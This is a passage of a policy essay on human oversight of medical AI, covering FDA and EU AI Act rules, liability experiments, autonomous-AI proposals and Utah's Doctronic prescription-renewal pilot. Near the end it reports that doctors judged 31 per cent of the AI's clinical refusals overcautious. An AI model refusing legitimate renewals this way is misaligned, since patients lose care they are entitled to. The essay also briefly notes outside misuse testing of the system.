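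Suppose the first program gives a smoker an 18 per cent risk over ten years. The doctor can remeasure his blood pressure, ask whether he still smokes, look up how the score performed in similar patients and discuss treatment at the next visit. If the second program gives him an 18 per cent risk over the next day, the doctor has to decide immediately whether to send him to hospital. Both programs could use the same data and display the same explanation, but the doctor has time to check it only with the first.

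FDA bases this distinction partly on the view that urgency increases automation bias, but the evidence for that is mixed. In Rosbach's pathology experiment, a ten-second countdown increased the weight experts gave the AI, but not the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones. A simpler and stronger argument for the distinction is that clinicians cannot review a recommendation without time to do so.

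That argument also counts against many exempt products, though. A family doctor with a full waiting room may not read a validation study for a ten-year risk score either. FDA considers how much time the intended use allows, which may be more than a doctor has.

Displaying the basis of a recommendation also does not help with omission errors, because software that misses a problem makes no recommendation to explain. The guidance names no products, but it lists sepsis and stroke alerts as devices, which would cover software that works like TREWS or Epic's sepsis model.

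### Software that reads images

Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion for exemption from the device rules, so explaining its output cannot exempt it. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis can be exempt. If the program also analyses the scan to produce those findings, it is a device, whether or not it provides a heat map.

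Jabbour's trial supports the stricter scrutiny of software that analyzes images, since heat maps did not restore the accuracy clinicians lost when a biased model advised them. But Congress based the distinction on type of data years before that trial, so software that works from text can receive less scrutiny. There is no good evidence that clinicians are better at catching errors in text-based advice.

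### Human oversight in the European Union

In the United States, making software reviewable can free a developer from device regulation. In the European Union, high-risk AI has to be reviewable in addition to meeting the other rules. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the AI Act's provision on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

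- understand its abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Hospitals that use such systems are "deployers", and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Van de Sande and colleagues set similar conditions for effective clinician review, but also wanted clinicians to have enough time. Neither source specifies how long a review should take or how many errors a reviewer should catch.

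The AI Act's clause on automation bias requires only that reviewers be enabled to stay aware of it. Existing evidence suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. In Skitka's flying task, teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the law puts this duty mainly on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning in the manual but doesn't control how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift, which the hospital decides.

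The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There is no such rule for medical AI, although European breast screening has long used two readers.

Most AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body must assess them before sale, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The oversight duties do not apply to these devices yet because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. That law took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

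The duties could change again before then. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal that would make the existing medical device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

### Who has a right to an explanation

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but most patients will not be able to use it. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask a deployer to explain clearly the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The right covers only decisions based on systems listed in Annex III of the Act, whereas medical devices are classed as high-risk under a different annex.

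So if software labels a woman's mammogram "normal" and the radiologist then misses her cancer, she would normally have no claim under Article 86. Some health-related uses of AI are on the list. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* mentions systems that decide eligibility for public healthcare, set health insurance prices or prioritise patients in emergencies.

AlgoSoc points out that the Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where European data protection law doesn't already provide one. That law's main provision covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a diagnosis that a doctor has really reviewed will usually fall outside it too. Even where Article 86 applies, the deployer has to explain the decision and the AI's part in it, but doesn't have to give a faithful account of how the model reached its output.

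### Whether clinicians can do what the rules assume

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that policy makes unrealistic demands of clinicians. To review a recommendation as the FDA guidance describes, for example, a doctor would have to judge whether the validation studies included similar patients, notice missing data and follow how the software applied its logic. If that took two minutes for each of 20 recommendations, it would add 40 minutes to the doctor's day.

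In an earlier article, *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Price criticised policymakers for adding a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses without considering how the two would work together. They proposed regulating the person and the algorithm as one system. For decision support, this could mean testing the software with ordinary clinicians at their normal workload, including on cases it gets wrong.

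Abulibdeh and colleagues wrote in the *Lancet* that clinician review offers more symbolic reassurance than protection. If they are right, patients need safeguards that still work when the reviewer misses an error. A hospital could test software on its own patients before using it, monitor its error rate afterwards and give someone the authority to switch it off.

The best-known measurement of nominal review comes from health insurance. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx had checked each claim against the treatments Cigna considered acceptable for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the rejections in batches.

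Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the review happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The example therefore concerns payment decisions and rule-based software, not diagnosis. But it shows that a doctor can sign an approval after almost no review, which a regulator who checked only for the signature would have missed.

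There is still a good case for keeping clinicians' duties. Clinicians sometimes catch dangerous advice, as the intensive care doctors did in Festor's simulation. They can also examine the patient and learn things that aren't in any record. A clinician with no duty to check would also have less reason to try, although the aviation experiments on accountability support this only weakly.

These arguments support a duty to review when the clinician has the time, information and authority to do it, but they don't justify relying on that review when those conditions are missing. The failure of nominal review also doesn't show that patients would be safer without a clinician.

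### How mock jurors judged a missed diagnosis

The FDA wants clinicians to rely on their own judgement, but a clinician who does so and is wrong may fare worse in court than if no AI had been used. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about patients or their families suing radiologists. In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other a lung abnormality in a patient who later died of cancer.

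The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The results for the brain bleed were:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| AI also found no bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in all four versions. In the bleed case, a correct AI warning raised the share of jurors who sided with the patient by about 17 percentage points compared with no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was 6 points lower than with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In the lung case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had detected the cancer.

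Bettelheim (2026) reported the 72.9 and 78.7 per cent figures in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, published by Axios in November 2026. The figures come from this 2025 experiment and are not new evidence.

Unlike the experiment's participants, real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the case with one another, and many cases settle before reaching a jury. The participants' judgment may still have been reasonable. A radiologist who has received a specific warning has had an extra chance to find the bleed, so missing it can fairly count as a worse mistake.

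### The incentive to defer

Radiologists don't get sued for correctly overriding a false alarm, so only wrong overrides reach a court. The experiment suggests that jurors will judge those harshly.

Suppose AI flags 100 brain scans that a radiologist believes are normal, and two of them show a bleed. If the radiologist orders further tests for all 100 patients, both bleeds are found but 98 patients have unnecessary tests. If the radiologist dismisses all the flags, two patients may be harmed. If both sue, jurors like those in the experiment would side with each patient about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent if the hospital had never bought the software. The radiologist bears the legal risk, while patients and insurers pay for the extra tests.

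Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes the same incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects this to lead to more follow-up tests, with more anxiety for patients and higher costs for everyone.

These experiments tested jurors, so they don't show that doctors behave this way. If clinicians do respond to the incentive, the effect on patients would depend on which mistakes they were already making. At Penda Health, clinical officers ignored far more good warnings than they followed bad ones, so pressure to heed warnings might have helped. In breast screening, where most of the AI's errors are false alarms, the same pressure could lead to many needless recalls.

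### Telling jurors the error rate

Bettelheim reports that disclosing the AI's error rates reduced the share of participants who ruled against the physician. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced support for the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI "gets everything perfect" and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn otherwise.

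The relevant error rate depends on what the AI did. If it flagged something the radiologist dismissed, jurors need to know how often its flags are false. The screening software in the earlier example would flag about six cancers and 75 healthy women in every 1,000 screened, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. A juror who knew this would understand why a careful radiologist dismisses most flags.

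Telling jurors how often the AI's flags are false won't always help the doctor. If only one flag in 50 were false, ignoring a flag would look reckless. That would be fair, since the doctor should have known how reliable the flags were.

### Reading the scan twice

The same group's next experiment, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered permanent brain damage.

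Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of these 142 (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan without AI and then with it, and 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) sided with the patient. The difference is 21.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 11 to 33. Penn State describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the relative increase in these figures is 41 per cent.

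The second reading made the radiologist seem more careful, but the patient suffered the same injury. The experiment can't show whether participants credited the radiologist for looking twice or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. Testing this would require another group in which the radiologist looked twice but saw the AI's result from the start.

A hospital might adopt double reading to protect its radiologists, but that wouldn't necessarily protect patients. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who formed a view first did no better when the AI was always wrong. A second reading also takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy the software. In Sweden, AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, and requiring two readings of every mammogram would remove much of that saving.

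### Following AI instead of standard treatment

Lawyers once expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI. Price and two colleagues suggested in 2019 that a doctor who followed unusual advice from an AI system would face greater legal risk, because courts favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction with US adults in March 2020. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and physicians. The physicians' responses matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US malpractice cases can go to a jury.

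Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or, in the 2020 version, one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision:

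| Dose the doctor gave | What the AI had recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The German physicians' 6.07 appears as 60.07 in the paper, evidently a misprint.)

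Every group gave its lowest rating to doctors who departed from both the AI and standard care. Doctors who gave the standard dose were also rated lower if the AI had advised against it. The drop was 1.22 points among US adults in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023. It was 0.24 among German physicians, which could easily be due to chance.

Providing standard care therefore did not fully protect a doctor who rejected the AI's advice, and following unusual advice was not clearly riskier than rejecting it. Both findings count against the 2019 prediction. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI.

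The US results, presented as a replication, match the earlier pattern but not its size. The advantage of agreeing with the AI shrank by about two-thirds in three years. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed, since both studies excluded many participants who failed checks on attention or understanding. Either way, a hospital lawyer should not treat any of these numbers as stable. They also come from a single invented case in which the treatment always did harm.

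### Moving liability away from clinicians

Juries are one reason doctors carry so much of the risk, and software licence agreements are another. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Clinician review can therefore shield a developer from liability even if the review did not help the patient.

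In *JAMA Health Forum*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University argued that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. According to Bettelheim, they also pointed out that people regularly hold the physician more responsible than the company that sold the AI, the organisation that adopted it or the regulator.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants developers to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also wants hospitals and other organisations that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

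This would shift more of the risk to those who can fix the software or decide whether to buy it. A developer that had to pay for missed bleeds would have a stronger reason to find out how often its product misses them and whether radiologists notice. But fully protecting physicians from liability would also weaken their incentive to check.

The protection would depend largely on what "as intended" means. To qualify for FDA's exemption, software must be intended for professionals who review its recommendations and do not rely primarily on them. A doctor who accepted a wrong recommendation without checking it has arguably not used the software as intended, and could lose the protection in the cases where automation bias caused the harm.

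## The proposal to let AI decide without a clinician

A more radical proposal than protecting doctors from liability is to take some decisions away from them altogether. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser, argued for this with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). They reject the physician Robert Wachter's view that the best care will come from doctors who use AI, and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class".

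### The argument

Emanuel and colleagues limit their claim to five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. Their argument about these tasks has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI alone already rivals or outperforms physicians, and the gap will probably widen.
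2. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, people who correct it make its results worse.
3. Distrust of algorithms and deskilling make people worse at correcting it.
4. AI alone is therefore likely to give better care than physicians, with or without AI.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some workflows, perhaps many, by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the article makes an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

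### AI compared with physicians

The article cites at least one comparison for each task:

| Task | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Favourable ratings for history-taking in 159 simulated visits (Google's AMIE) | 85% | 50% |
| Diagnosis | Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex cases (OpenAI's o3) | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases |
| Choosing tests | 56 difficult cases with an $8,000 budget (Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator) | About four times as many correct diagnoses, at 19.1% lower cost | |
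| Treatment | Appropriate treatment in the AMIE visits | 90% | 37% |
| Chronic disease | Median time for patients with type 2 diabetes to reach the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

Only the insulin study was a randomised trial with real patients, and it tested the narrowest task, adjusting the dose of one drug.

The physicians in the Microsoft test had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access, which made the comparison unfair. Microsoft published a fairer comparison in *Science* in October 2026 and describes it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and this time the physicians had reference materials. The AI was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians were right on 36 per cent. On more typical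 emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

This is strong evidence for the first premise when the task is diagnosing simulated cases. It doesn't test the second premise, because it compares AI with physicians, not with physicians reviewing the AI's answers.

Medical Economics reports that a few studies since 2024 found physicians matching or beating AI, for example on cases with atypical features. A meta-analysis of 83 studies also found no clear advantage for AI, but Emanuel's group dismisses it because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable, since newer models are much better, but the group's best-known medical evidence about doctors working with AI is just as old.

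### Whether reviewers make the results worse

That evidence is a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Everett's group compared with its own later trial. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using GPT-4 had a median of 76 per cent, so the physicians could have raised their median by 16 points by copying the model's answers.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. Many of the physicians were new to generative AI, and later trials found smaller gaps, of 11.5 points in Pakistan and about 2 points in Everett's trial when physicians saw the AI's assessment first. The size of the gap clearly varies, but the trials differed in too many ways to show what narrowed it.

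Two broader reviews bear on the second premise. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining humans and AI improved results when the humans were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physician-AI teams did no better than AI alone. This suggests that physicians add nothing to the AI's accuracy, but it does not show that they reduce it.

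The second premise can't be a general rule, because the joint-accuracy formula doesn't include the clinician's accuracy when working alone. Suppose an AI is right for 900 of 1,000 patients and a clinician alone would be right for 800. If the clinician overturns 2 per cent of the AI's right answers and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong ones, the pair is right for 912, so the less accurate clinician has improved on the AI's result. If the clinician overturns 10 per cent of the right answers and still corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones, the pair is right for only 840.

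Emanuel's group gives two reasons to expect the worse result. One is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject advice from an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate. About 75 per cent of studies on the subject found it, and it is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, but the colonoscopy evidence for it is weak and mixed.

These two reasons support each other less than the article suggests. Doctors who have come to depend on AI will rarely override it, and a doctor who never overrides it can't make its results worse. Deskilling alone would therefore make review useless rather than harmful. Review does harm only if doctors still override the AI often and are bad at judging when to do it.

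### How radiologists misjudge AI predictions

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same image.

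Suppose 10 per cent of patients like this one have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a cloudy patch that is five times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds become 5 to 9, a probability of 36 per cent. The AI then reports a finding that is also five times as likely in patients with pneumonia. If it is responding to the same patch, the probability should stay at 36 per cent, but a radiologist who counts the patch twice will put it at 74 per cent. If the AI has found something separate, 74 per cent is correct, and a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight will estimate too low a probability.

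Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to both. This supports part of Emanuel's argument in radiology, the one specialty he exempts. But it also suggests that radiologists should keep the cases they read better than the AI does. The clinical history helped radiologists, which shows that doctors can use information the AI lacks.

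### From test cases to patients

Medical Economics reports that Emanuel's group compares medicine to chess, where computers alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams by 2017. Unlike a chess player, who sees the whole board and knows the result within hours, a doctor lacks some of the relevant information until someone presses on the patient's abdomen or phones a relative, and may never learn the outcome.

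Most test cases leave out the work of examining the patient, deciding what to record and putting it in medical language, because a clinician has already done it. Microsoft's study is better because the AI had to ask for information, but someone had already produced the findings it could ask for. epocrates points out that the exchange of information between a model and its user is a known point of failure.

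Testing AI on real patients solves only part of the problem. Medical Brief describes a study by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026, that compared second opinions from AI and from physicians on randomly selected emergency patients. But a second opinion depends on someone else having seen the patient first. Medical Brief quotes a warning that the study "does not demonstrate that AI is safe for routine clinical use".

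Test cases also need a known answer, so they favour diseases that a test can confirm. Many patients in general practice never get a firm diagnosis, and the best decision is often to wait a week. A system that is excellent at naming rare diseases could order too many tests for people with ordinary headaches.

Rare, catastrophic errors are even harder to study. If an AI makes a fatal mistake in one of every 2,000 patients, a test with 377 cases has only about a 17 per cent chance of including one. If it did include one, the mistake would usually count the same as any other wrong answer. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop the worst errors. In Festor's simulation, intensive care doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses.

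An AI's accuracy can also change when it is used on different patients. The COVID-19 classifiers failed on X-rays from other hospitals, and Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds in Michigan and Atlanta. Clinicians do not reliably detect such changes, since few physicians in the heart-sound experiment reported that the system had become worse. Someone has to measure the error rate whether or not a clinician reviews each case.

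### Replies from physicians

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, rejected the proposal in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) by asking whether people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many would not, but their preference doesn't show which kind of care is safer.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* makes a stronger objection. Decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that doing better on measurable steps, such as following guidelines, doesn't necessarily improve patients' health. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

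The Kenyan trial is a good reason to demand evidence about patients' health, but it can't show that clinicians should stay involved. The AI only advised clinical officers, who often didn't fully follow its advice. Emanuel could argue that the officers were the reason patients didn't benefit, and the trial can't settle this because it had no group treated by AI alone.

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, writing in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, accept that AI may become better at diagnosis. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that deciding what to do next has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. An 84-year-old with an irregular heartbeat may need a blood thinner to prevent a stroke, but if she often falls, the drug could cause a dangerous bleed. Even perfect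 estimates of both risks would not show which she would rather take.

This objection applies directly to the fourth of Emanuel's tasks, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines. Parsons and Rodman write, "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine". If a test counts every departure from a guideline as an error, it will penalise doctors who had good reasons to depart.

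Parsons and Rodman also argue that someone has to answer for such decisions, and that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently. This part of their case is less convincing as an argument about safety, because a stake in the outcome can also make doctors order needless tests to protect themselves, and an AI can ask patients what they prefer. A company can be made to pay for harm, although Parsons and Rodman would say that paying is not the same as taking responsibility for a decision.

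Their view also counts against much of today's clinician review. They write that ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A doctor who approves a batch of AI decisions without reading them doesn't meet that condition.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, appeared three months before Emanuel's. It accepts that AI alone can outperform people who have access to it on complex reasoning tasks, which contradicts a long-standing belief in medical computing that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. But many participants in the studies behind this finding had never used advanced generative AI, so the article treats retraining clinicians, giving them different work and replacing them as three options that researchers should study in real patient care.

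### Between full review and none

Hospitals have options between reviewing every AI decision and reviewing none. They can let AI act alone on low-risk cases and send the rest to clinicians, let it act alone and have clinicians audit a sample of its decisions afterwards, or begin with full review and reduce it as results accumulate.

An audit measures how often the AI is wrong, but it does not protect most patients from its errors. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a month, five of them dangerous. If clinicians check a random 5 per cent, the month's sample has about a 23 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. Checking 10 per cent raises the chance to 41 per cent. Over a year, the 5 per cent sample is about 95 per cent likely to include a dangerous decision, but by then roughly 60 patients will have been exposed to one. Checking a larger share of decisions about risky drugs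 or unusual patients would find problems sooner.

Reducing review in stages requires deciding how many good results are enough. If no serious error occurs in *n* independent cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 250 such cases, that upper limit is 1.2 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such cases.

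### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a combination of these designs. The state can temporarily suspend some rules for AI companies, and in January 2026 it launched a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

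The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that it covers 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't renew controlled substances.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit the guidelines, it approves the renewal. If they conflict or suggest a problem, it sends the patient to a doctor. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one.

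The agreement reduces review in three phases:

| Phase | Original plan | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The state has since made it harder to leave the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 renewals separately, and the office must approve the move to the next phase. This is a clear improvement because, under the original plan, renewals for 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure tablets could have led to unsupervised renewals of blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills) and flecainide (for abnormal heart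 rhythms).

### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

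The 97 per cent figure is calculated in a way that favours the AI. Of every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor approved about 910 and questioned the other 90. A second doctor reviewed only those 90 and approved about 60. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the 910, which could have lowered the figure.

The doctors worked for Doctronic and could see the AI's recommendation, so automation bias could have made them agree with it more often. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A patient taking lisinopril for high blood pressure may feel well while the drug is harming their kidneys. If the patient wrongly says that a recent blood test was normal, the AI and the reviewing doctor will probably make the same mistake.

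Access to medical records would help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state medical board, lists better record requirements among the changes to the pilot. The slides also report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

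The AI seems to have erred mostly on the side of caution. When it declined to renew a prescription for clinical reasons, doctors agreed in 69 per cent of cases and called the other 31 per cent overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a needless delay, but the agreement rates measured before the change would no longer apply to the system in use.

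About three months after the launch, the state said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

These results all come from the first phase, when a doctor had to authorise every renewal, so they can't show what happens to patients when the AI acts alone. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026, and Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the state.

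### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's head told ABC News that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from news reports. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that it would involve the board more, and the two have since formed a working group.

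The board's warning is reasonable, but ordinary renewals can have the same problem. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the chatbot's questions could make some renewals safer. Nearly every county in Utah also has a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of its area, so some patients would otherwise run out of medicine. A fair trial would randomly assign renewal requests to the AI alone, the AI with a doctor's review, or usual care, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits.

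Responsibility is less clear than the state suggests. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that patients can still sue. But under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor who relies on the AI and acts only as the named prescriber. By Parsons and Rodman's standard, that doctor has not taken ownership of the decision, because they may never have considered it.

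Utah is already going beyond renewals. It has authorised another company, Nolla Health, to use AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams and other topical drugs. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk, but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended (Stanford Law School, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). Good results for blood pressure tablets would be weak evidence that an AI can safely make a new diagnosis.
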